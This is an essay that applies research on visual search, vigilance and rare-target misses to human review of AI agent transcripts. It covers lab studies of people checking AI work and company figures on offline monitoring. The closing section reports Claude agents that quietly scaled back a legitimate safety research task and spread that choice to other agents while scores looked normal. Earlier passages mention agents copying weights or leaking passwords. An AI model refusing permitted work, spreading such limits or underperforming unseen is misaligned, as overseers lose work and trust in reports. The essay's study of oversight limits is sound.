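Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether people speed up whichever answer they give most often. They raised target prevalence in a simulated baggage search to 98%, so that "target present" became the usual answer. People took much longer to give the rare answer, "no target", and made more false alarms, but they did not give the usual answer any faster.

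In a second experiment, the prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. People's criterion changed with it, and so did the time they took to answer that there was no target. Their sensitivity and the time they took to find targets did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two separate settings, the criterion for calling an object a target and the quitting threshold, which determines how long a person searches before giving up.

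The quitting threshold matters because nobody can recognize a target they have not looked at. If each bag holds 20 objects and a screener checks them one at a time in random order, always stopping after 14, they will never look at the target in 30% of the bags that contain one. Telling this screener to be more suspicious of doubtful objects would not help with those bags. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

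*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1–30% and a prevalence of 40–60%. People's criterion was stricter at low prevalence by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity was lower by 0.13 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

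The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also identified about 140 comparisons that met their requirements, but fewer than half had enough data to use. Most of the low prevalences they could include were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, so the average is weak evidence about a stream of AI outputs in which one in 10,000 is harmful.

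### Very rare items, and professionals at work

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied much rarer targets using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect X-rayed bags. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

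The players were looking for all 78 items at once, so expecting an empty bag was not why they missed the rare ones. How often each item appeared strongly affected whether players found it. Players also had less practice at recognizing rare items, and the game's data can't easily separate the effect of little practice from that of low expectation. In ordinary work, the two usually occur together.

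This result suggests a problem for batch review. One in every 20 transcripts in a flagged queue might be harmful, which is not especially rare by laboratory standards. But if nearly all the harmful ones show an agent taking forbidden shortcuts in its code, and one in several thousand shows an agent copying its own weights to another server, reviewers may well miss the copying because it is still ultra-rare.

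Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In North America, screening mammograms reveal an estimated three or four cancers per 1,000 women (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that daily prevalence barely changed. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

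This comparison is the closest to a direct test of the low-prevalence effect in the workplace, because the images were the same in both settings and the readers were experts doing their own job. With 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the clinical miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. In the later session, for instance, radiologists had less reason to avoid calling a mammogram suspicious, because a false alarm did not bring a healthy woman back to the hospital for more tests.

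Training doesn't appear to protect people from the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much their criterion shifted. Lyu and colleagues cite work showing the effect in newly trained airport screeners and in laboratory specialists who check cervical smears for cancer.

Some of the most alarming figures from airports are weaker evidence that rarity causes misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That number comes from tests in 2015, in which undercover investigators got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators were trying to hide the items, and some of the items got past body searches rather than X-ray machines, so rarity alone can't explain the miss rate.

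### Unexpected objects in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes made by one of two basketball teams. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked into the game and pounded their chest. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, note that about half of observers fail to report the gorilla, even when the experimenters ask in several ways.

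Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, repeated the demonstration with experts doing a familiar task. They asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of lung scans for nodules, small, round, white spots that can be signs of cancer. In the last stack, they inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at where it was.

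Unlike the gorilla study, *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with an abnormality they should report. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung cancer, and two-thirds of them missed a breast mass 9 cm across in the final scan. When another 30 radiologists were told to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. More experienced radiologists were no less likely to overlook the mass.

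That comparison shows how inattentional blindness differs from a low-prevalence miss. A screener who misses a gun in the thousandth bag was looking for guns and knew what they look like, but required too much evidence or stopped too early. The radiologists who missed the breast mass were not looking for breast masses. The mass was just as rare for the second group, but their task included looking for it, and nearly all of them found it. Making targets more common would help the screener, whereas the radiologists who missed the mass needed a broader idea of what to look for.

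The two kinds of miss may still come from the same limits on vision. Wolfe and colleagues argue that each time people fix their eyes on a spot, they can identify only some of what is in view. In a display of letters, 17 might be close enough to identify, but a person could process at most 8 to 12 of them in a quarter of a second. What people are looking for determines which items they select, so someone searching for small white nodules will select small white things and pass over a large dark gorilla, even while looking straight at it. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) reply that one mechanism can produce several distinct failures, which experimenters should tell apart.

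Many real tasks fall between searching for a known target and noticing something completely unexpected. Radiologists are supposed to report incidental findings, which are signs of disease other than the one they are checking for. Wu and Wolfe point out that radiologists train for this and know what such findings look like, so they don't depend on finding them by chance.

In a laboratory version of this situation, people look for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and at the same time for any member of three categories, such as any animal. Wolfe and colleagues report that people miss many more of the categorical targets than the specific ones, especially when the categorical targets are rare. Every object is easy to identify, and people have no obvious reason to look at the shoe more often than at the animal. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people take longer to decide that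 an object belongs to a category than to recognize a specific object, and sometimes move on before they have decided. An instruction to report "anything harmful" in an AI system's output is also categorical, and much vaguer than "any animal".

### Missing the second target

People who have found one target in an image are sometimes less likely to find another. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that someone who has found a target feels satisfied and stops looking. Many psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", because people might also keep looking and still miss the second target, for example because they look mainly for things that resemble the first.

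Researchers measure the effect by comparing how often people find a target when it is alone with how often they find it after already finding another. If people find a faint target in 80% of images where it is the only one, but in 60% of images where they have already found a conspicuous one, the effect is 20 percentage points.

Time pressure may make this worse. innovations-report's *Contraband could hide in plain sight* describes experiments by Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in which people searched for T shapes. Those who had to keep up a brisk pace set by the researchers were worse at finding the second target. But the drop in accuracy for second targets doesn't appear in every task. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* found none in either of its two experiments, although people did miss more of the targets defined by category.

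If the effect extends to reading, it would matter for agent transcripts, which can contain several problems of unequal importance. A reviewer who notices on page two that an agent skipped a test might write that up, read the rest less carefully, and miss a worse problem, such as a password that the agent posted on page nine. The transcript would still count as caught in a tally of flagged transcripts.

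### Time on the task

Another line of research began with radar operators. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) recount in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that Mackworth (1948) had operators watch a hand move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional irregular jumps. They began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes, and their performance kept falling until about half an hour in. Short breaks restored their performance, but it got worse when they also had to listen for a telephone.

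This decline with time is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, people's sensitivity usually fell over the session and their criterion became stricter. The low-prevalence effect could partly explain the stricter criterion, since people learn during the session how rarely targets appear.

Findings from vigilance studies may not apply to people who work at their own pace. Speed and colleagues note that in a meta-analysis of 42 such studies, no signal lasted longer than a second and a half. Someone whose mind wandered for two seconds could miss a signal and have no chance to see it again. At an airport, a bag stays on the screen until the screener moves it along, so a brief lapse need not cause a miss.

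Results for self-paced inspection are mixed. In one field study, observers in aircraft looking for noxious weeds got worse over several hours. In another, inspectors who used electric currents to look for flaws did as well at the end of four hours as at the start. In studies of baggage search, performance sometimes declined and sometimes didn't. A 1985 review by Craig observed that inspectors often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time before another part of the job interrupts them. American airport screeners had a 30-minute limit on X-ray duty when Speed and colleagues wrote, but the limit's origin was unclear.

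A person who watches an agent work live has a task much like Mackworth's, because the actions go by at the agent's speed and the person has to catch a harmful one before it takes effect. A person who reads finished transcripts from a queue has a task more like the baggage screener's. The evidence for a steep decline in the first half hour therefore applies better to live oversight than to batch review, although tired reviewers surely do worse eventually.

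### Changes on operators' displays

Researchers have also looked for change blindness among operators of complex equipment, who have a professional reason to notice when a display changes.

DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events on a Combat Information Display*, tested people on a simulated naval display that showed ships and aircraft as symbols. Important changes happened while the operators were attending to another part of the job. When they returned to the display, they could not always pick out the symbol that had changed, although there were few to choose from. Durlach (2004), in *Change Blindness and Its Implications for Complex Monitoring and Control Systems Design and Operator Training*, argued that such systems are especially prone to change blindness because operators divide their time between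 several screens and tasks, windows open and close over each other, and several things may change at once. The visual signal of any one change is therefore easily lost.

A reviewer switches between displays in the same way when they read a transcript in one window and keep a dashboard of running agents open in another. They will usually be looking elsewhere when an agent's status changes. The comparison is weaker for a reviewer who reads one finished transcript at a time, since nothing in it changes while they look away.

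### When people widen a rare category

Rarity can also make people report more, unlike in the experiments described so far in this section. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of colored dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colors ranged from clearly purple to clearly blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range, but this share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

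People did the same with judgments that depend more on meaning. When threatening faces became rare, people came to see milder faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people began to reject proposals they would previously have accepted. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to stay consistent. The proposals are especially relevant to batch review because people had to read them and apply a standard with no sharp boundary.

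Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari, suspected that feedback explained the difference. In most experiments on rare targets, people learn after each trial whether they were right, but Levari's participants did not. Lyu and colleagues tested 60 people online, 51 of whom gave usable data. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. Half of the first 200 dots in each series were blue, and the share then dropped to 10% without warning.

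With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop, and sometimes rejected dots that were plainly blue. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted bumpy shapes from rounded ones. The result with feedback was the same, but without it, people widened the category only if they had not just completed the series with feedback. Those who had just completed that series seemed to keep the strict criterion they had learned.

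Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can observe about their own answers. Suppose someone mislabels 10% of the blue dots and 10% of the purple ones. If 100 of 200 dots are blue, they make ten misses and ten false alarms. If only 20 are blue, they make two misses and 18 false alarms. With feedback, they see that nearly all their errors are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Without feedback, they notice only that their share of "blue" answers has dropped from 50% to 18%. They may suspect they have become too strict and say "blue" more often to compensate.

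Later work supports the first half of this account better than the second. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward strictness in search experiments with feedback on every trial than in those without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, found that low prevalence made people stricter only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, but not to a statistically significant degree. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, where removing feedback eliminated the strictness without reliably making people more lenient.

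Feedback also can't be the only source of strictness. Radiologists seldom learn immediately whether they were right about a mammogram, yet they missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the session where cancers were common. They already knew that cancer is rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* limits the claim to people with no prior knowledge of the prevalence, for whom feedback can determine the direction of the effect.

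### Undefined targets and scarce feedback

An airport screener has a list of prohibited items and a radiologist has a textbook of diseases, but an AI reviewer often has only a general description of harm. When a known harm is rare, the reviewer faces the ordinary low-prevalence problem. When the agent does something nobody thought to list, the reviewer is more like a radiologist who has been told to look for nodules and may miss other things. More examples of known harms would help with the first problem but might worsen the second by tying the reviewer's attention more closely to those examples.

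Feedback in these experiments came after every trial, which is impossible in most real review. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, points out that if someone already knew the right answer, nobody would need the human screener. AI reviewers do get some feedback, but it is likely to be one-sided. An engineer may tell a reviewer that a reported transcript was harmless, but a reviewer who passes a harmful one will usually hear nothing unless the harm comes to light later. If Lyu and colleagues are right about why feedback makes people stricter, hearing only about false alarms should make reviewers stricter still. None of these experiments tested one-sided feedback, and Lyu and colleagues say the effects of even intermittent feedback are unknown.

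It is therefore hard to predict whether a given reviewer will become stricter or more lenient. Reviewers who know that harm is rare, and who hear about their false alarms, will probably report less. Reviewers who judge vague qualities such as "manipulative" or "disrespectful", without feedback or knowing how common they are, might report milder and milder cases. If the AI system was improving over the same period, the number of reports would then understate the improvement.

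The same reviewer could both widen a category, which affects doubtful cases they have looked at, and quit early, which affects cases they never reach. For example, they could flag more and more slightly rude replies and still stop reading long transcripts before the damaging command near the end. The temptation to stop early is also much greater with transcripts than with bags. Speed and colleagues assumed about ten seconds per bag when planning their study, and a 10,000-word transcript takes about 250 times as long.

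## Experiments with people reviewing AI outputs

Controlled experiments in which people check AI outputs are recent and mostly small. In two of the studies described here, people judged several items as a set, while in most of the others they checked an AI's work one piece at a time.

### Judging a set as a whole

Chen and Jiao came closest to testing ensemble perception in AI review. They showed 50 people grids of eight posters and asked which one they liked most. They made the posters by hand because image generators would have given them too little control over how much the designs varied. Each poster had a style score from −3 (sparse) to +3 (busy), with zero as the center. Eight high-variance sets covered the whole range, and eight low-variance sets stayed between −1 and +1. People chose a central poster in 56% of the high-variance grids and 34% of the low-variance ones. Chen and Jiao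 interpret this as evidence that people are drawn more strongly to the average when the designs vary more.

The comparison depends on which posters count as central. Each low-variance set contained four posters with a score of zero, but Chen and Jiao counted only two of them, to match the number in the high-variance sets. Those two received 34% of the choices, and the other six posters received 66%. If the two uncounted central posters were as popular as the average of those six, they would have received 22%, bringing the central share to 56%, the same as in the high-variance sets. If they were as popular as the two counted posters, the central share would have been 68%.

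A consistent preference for moderately busy posters could produce the reported contrast without any impression of the average, because choices would be split among four such posters in a low-variance grid but only two in a high-variance one. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that people perceived the average.

In the high-variance grids, people did choose the two central posters more often than the 25% expected from random choice. Chen and Jiao acknowledge that this could reflect a general tendency to choose a compromise over an extreme. The central posters may also have looked better, since the designs at the ends of the scale were the barest and the most crowded. Showing the same poster at the center of one set and the edge of another would show whether people preferred the design or its position in the set, but not why they preferred the position.

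In a second task, people chose the poster that best represented each set. They picked a central one in 66% of high-variance grids and 38% of low-variance ones. The same counting problem applies, and a central poster is a correct choice in this task. Neither task asked people to find a bad item, and someone who didn't choose the strangest poster may still have noticed it immediately.

People may give extra weight to mistakes in a set. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments with 33 people each. A simulated AI highlighted people near railway tracks in sequences of ten images, and sometimes missed someone. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on each image, then watched the sequence again and rated its performance across all ten.

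In the first experiment, when the AI missed people in plain view, ratings averaged 69.0 for single images and 53.9 for whole sequences. When the missed people were harder to see, the averages were 74.5 for single images and 66.2 for sequences. When the AI made no mistakes, both averages were about 95. In the other two experiments, participants also rated sequences with mistakes 5 to 11 points lower than the average rating of the images in them.

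This is the opposite of outlier discounting. But the participants had already examined and rated every image, so the experiment tests how people weigh mistakes they had a good chance to notice. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed those mistakes in a quick look at all ten images.

The overall ratings also poorly reflected how often the AI had failed. In the first experiment, the average rating was 68.9 when the AI missed people in two images, 55.5 when it missed them in three and 57.8 when it missed them in all ten. The missed person's position mattered more. For people who were hard to see, the average was 36.3 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks, even though the instructions said that the AI could not assess danger. A reviewer's overall rating of a batch may likewise depend more on its worst output than on the number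 of bad ones.

### Defects that pass the automated checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice mistakes in an agent's code when nothing alerts them. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that automated checks caught, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

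In one task, the agent wrote a function to total each customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the problem, because the total should have been zero. In another, the function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes that ran back to back.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate was 75% for the ignored refunds and 8% for the back-to-back classes, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants recognized another four defects but failed to fix them, so they recognized about 45% in total.

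The participants' messages, tests and edits show where the 43 failures occurred:

- In six, participants did nothing beyond the required automated checks.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code.
- In five, they tested for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there.
- In five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.
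- In four, they recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Most of these failures happened before the participant had any evidence to interpret. In those cases, the remedy would be to choose better tests rather than to look more carefully at the screen.

Smart glasses recorded participants' eye movements. Overall, people who fixed a silent defect shifted their gaze less often (147 fixations a minute, compared with 167 for those who missed one). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the pattern was reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures either. The gaze results cover only general eye movements, so unlike the chest X-ray studies, they don't show how often people looked straight at a defect without recognizing it.

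Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the difference must be the time it took to make the repair, so making people spend longer wouldn't necessarily have the same benefit.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but they recognized more of the defects. Practice and feedback may both have helped.

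A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an occasional obvious problem would do little to keep a reviewer careful in a mostly harmless queue, because the next transcript would usually be clean.

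### Giving reviewers more of the record

People can also miss mistakes because the record of an agent's work is too long to read or omits something they need. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 technology workers. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a transcript of its steps with screenshots.

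In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

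The second study tested three shorter accounts of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a reasonable process even when the agent carried out a step badly.

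For the third study, the researchers built an interface based on the specification. The interface marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the relevant part of the transcript. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard transcript. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard transcript | New interface |
|---|---|---|
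| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people identified a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With 48 judgments per interface, the difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They rejected two correct answers with the standard transcript and none with the new interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

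The increase in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers was large, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The interval for the time saved includes no effect. The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. They relied on the agent's own account, so when an agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement.

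*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what people need to see before they approve an agent's next action. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent copies the raw invoices into a file. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

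Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the action's exact details reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The rate was 24.2% with the fourth interface, which presented the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

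They also rejected more of the safe requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% for the short description. If rejecting an unsafe request is a hit and rejecting a safe one is a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, meaning people became better at telling the requests apart. The criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19, meaning they also became more willing to reject requests.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the largest gains came from giving people facts that the short description left out. The gain from reorganizing facts people already had was smaller and less certain. After statistical adjustment, the fourth interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had the full transcript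 in both conditions, so the new interface mostly offered better organization.

### Confidence and detection

People in several of these experiments were about as confident when they missed a mistake as when they caught one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who failed to fix a silent defect rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Learning their first-round results didn't significantly change this.

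*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar gap in a larger experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct AI-written assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, but reported similar confidence in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

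Expertise doesn't guarantee a high hit rate either. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts checked the system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

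Reviewers' confidence might not fall when they miss a mistake, because plausible work with an overlooked defect looks the same to them as sound work. People make a related error when they overestimate how likely they are to notice changes in pictures.

This makes confidence ratings less useful for deciding which outputs need a second look. If Dissanayake and colleagues had sent every solution with a confidence rating of 3 or below to another reviewer, that person would have seen only 9 of the 43 unresolved silent defects. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated how carefully they had checked, on a five-point scale, an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than others, so a manager could compare one person's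 ratings across tasks but not ratings from different people.

Better information may bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the fourth interface. Better-judged confidence may not explain the whole drop, because the score also improves when people make more correct decisions.

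### The missing direct test

In the experiments where people looked for mistakes in an AI's work, mistakes were far more common than harm is likely to be in a real review queue.

| Study | What people checked | Share with a mistake or unsafe action | Share people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | An agent's code | Two-thirds, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects fixed |
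| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | An agent's answers | Half | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues | An agent's requests for approval | Half | 45–76%, depending on the interface |
| *EduPanel* | An AI's ratings of videos | About a quarter | 44% |

A search of research preprints found no experiment that varied both how many AI transcripts people reviewed together and how rare the harmful ones were. There therefore appears to be no direct test of the central claim that people who review AI outputs in bulk take in the average and miss the rare harmful one.

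The claim's rarity part has better indirect support than its averaging part. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. At a prevalence of 10%, the lowest tested, they missed 51.1%, even though the experimenters had told them the prevalence. The task resembles data labeling for AI systems, but it requires only a glance at one picture, whereas reviewing a transcript requires reading.

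Studies of AI review provide little evidence that people average the outputs they see. Chen and Jiao's contrast has a simpler explanation than averaging, and Müller's participants gave mistakes more weight than a plain average would. Neither study tested whether forming an impression of the whole set makes people overlook a harmful item.

Field data can show how reviewers' behavior changes over many outputs, but usually not what they miss. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written code changes on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Across ten stages of each person's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first stage to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written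 changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. The agents' code may also have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. The study didn't measure code quality or missed defects, so it can't show that the reviewers let more problems through.

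*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer instead of testing people. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 42% when it checked only the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, so it isn't evidence of how people perform. Turan names an experiment with human reviewers as the next step.

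The time required may be one reason researchers haven't run the direct test. If one transcript in 100 is harmful and each takes five minutes to review, a reviewer would need about 167 hours to encounter 20 harmful ones, whereas the sessions in Hossain and colleagues' study lasted 20 minutes.

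## What companies report about human review of AI agents

AI companies use agents internally to write code and do research, and some now publish figures on how people check that work. These figures describe real review at full scale, which no laboratory experiment does. But each company chooses what to publish and how to count it.

### From the monitor to the reviewer

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement. Monitors read transcripts offline, after the agents have acted, and people decide how to respond to what the monitors flag.

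Monitors flag far more transcripts than people can read, so other AI models filter and summarize the flagged material first. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes one such method, hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This can expose harm that no single interaction reveals, such as a click farm, which generates fake traffic through many clicks that each look harmless. The monitor also has instructions to flag overt harm that isn't on its list. If the first summary omits a detail, the second will too, unless someone goes back to the original.

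OpenAI uses a different filter for conversations with users. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then group the problems they find by theme. These conversations are roughly twice as likely as others to violate the company's rules for model behavior. That helps reviewers find common problems, but a problem that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations would still occur in only about two in 1,000 of those selected. The filter also misses harmful replies that please the user.

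Offline review can be slow. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quote Anthropic as saying that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all, although they would presumably speed up in an emergency.

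### The share that people read

Each week, Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag, or one in 2,000. OpenAI escalated about 1,000 coding-agent transcripts out of tens of millions over five months, or roughly 46 a week. The weekly figures are close, though the companies may define a flag and a review differently.

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues had to estimate it to find the share that people see. They combined the company's weekly count of flags with a flagging rate of one to two transcripts per thousand, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would come from 50 to 100 million transcripts. Fifty reviews are then between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total, or one transcript in every one to two million.

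For OpenAI, the corresponding range is 0.001–0.01%, because 1,000 is 0.01% of ten million and 0.001% of 100 million. Pistillo and colleagues' headline claim is that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. The estimate for Anthropic could be a hundred times too low and that claim would still hold.

The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and some transcripts record much more work than others. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If those agents produced all 50 to 100 million transcripts, each agent finished one every three to six minutes on average, around the clock. Many transcripts would then have to be short, so the share of transcripts that people read could differ a lot from the share of the agents' work that they read.

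The figures also count only dedicated safety review, so they leave out people who check an agent's output as part of their own work, such as an engineer who reads the code before using it.

Human review of a tiny share of transcripts can still be useful, but its value depends almost entirely on how well the filters choose them. If 50 of the week's 100,000 flagged transcripts were seriously harmful and the filters passed exactly those 50, people would see every serious case that the monitors had caught. If the filters chose 50 at random, people would see a serious case about once every 40 weeks.

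### The notebook nobody opened

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to July 15, describes a case in which people supervising agents looked at the wrong material. The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recounts it in detail.

Several Claude agents on a safety research task had to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly, and followed their progress through scores, datasets and summaries.

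One agent became concerned that it was helping to get harmful data past safety monitoring. It acknowledged that the work was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. The automated scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had abandoned part of the task.

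The agents had written their decision in plain language, but it went unnoticed until someone opened the notebook. That person understood the entry, so this wasn't a failure of perception like those in the vision experiments. A researcher who checked every score individually would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the agents' datasets still scored well. The scores apparently didn't measure whether the agents were trying anything new.

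The slow pace of the work gave the researchers one useful clue. A person with some idea of how fast the project should move could act on it, but the scoring system did not flag a problem. The agents also made the problem easy to diagnose by writing their decisions and reasons in the notebook. If they had not recorded their reasons, the researchers might have attributed the slow progress to ordinary difficulty.

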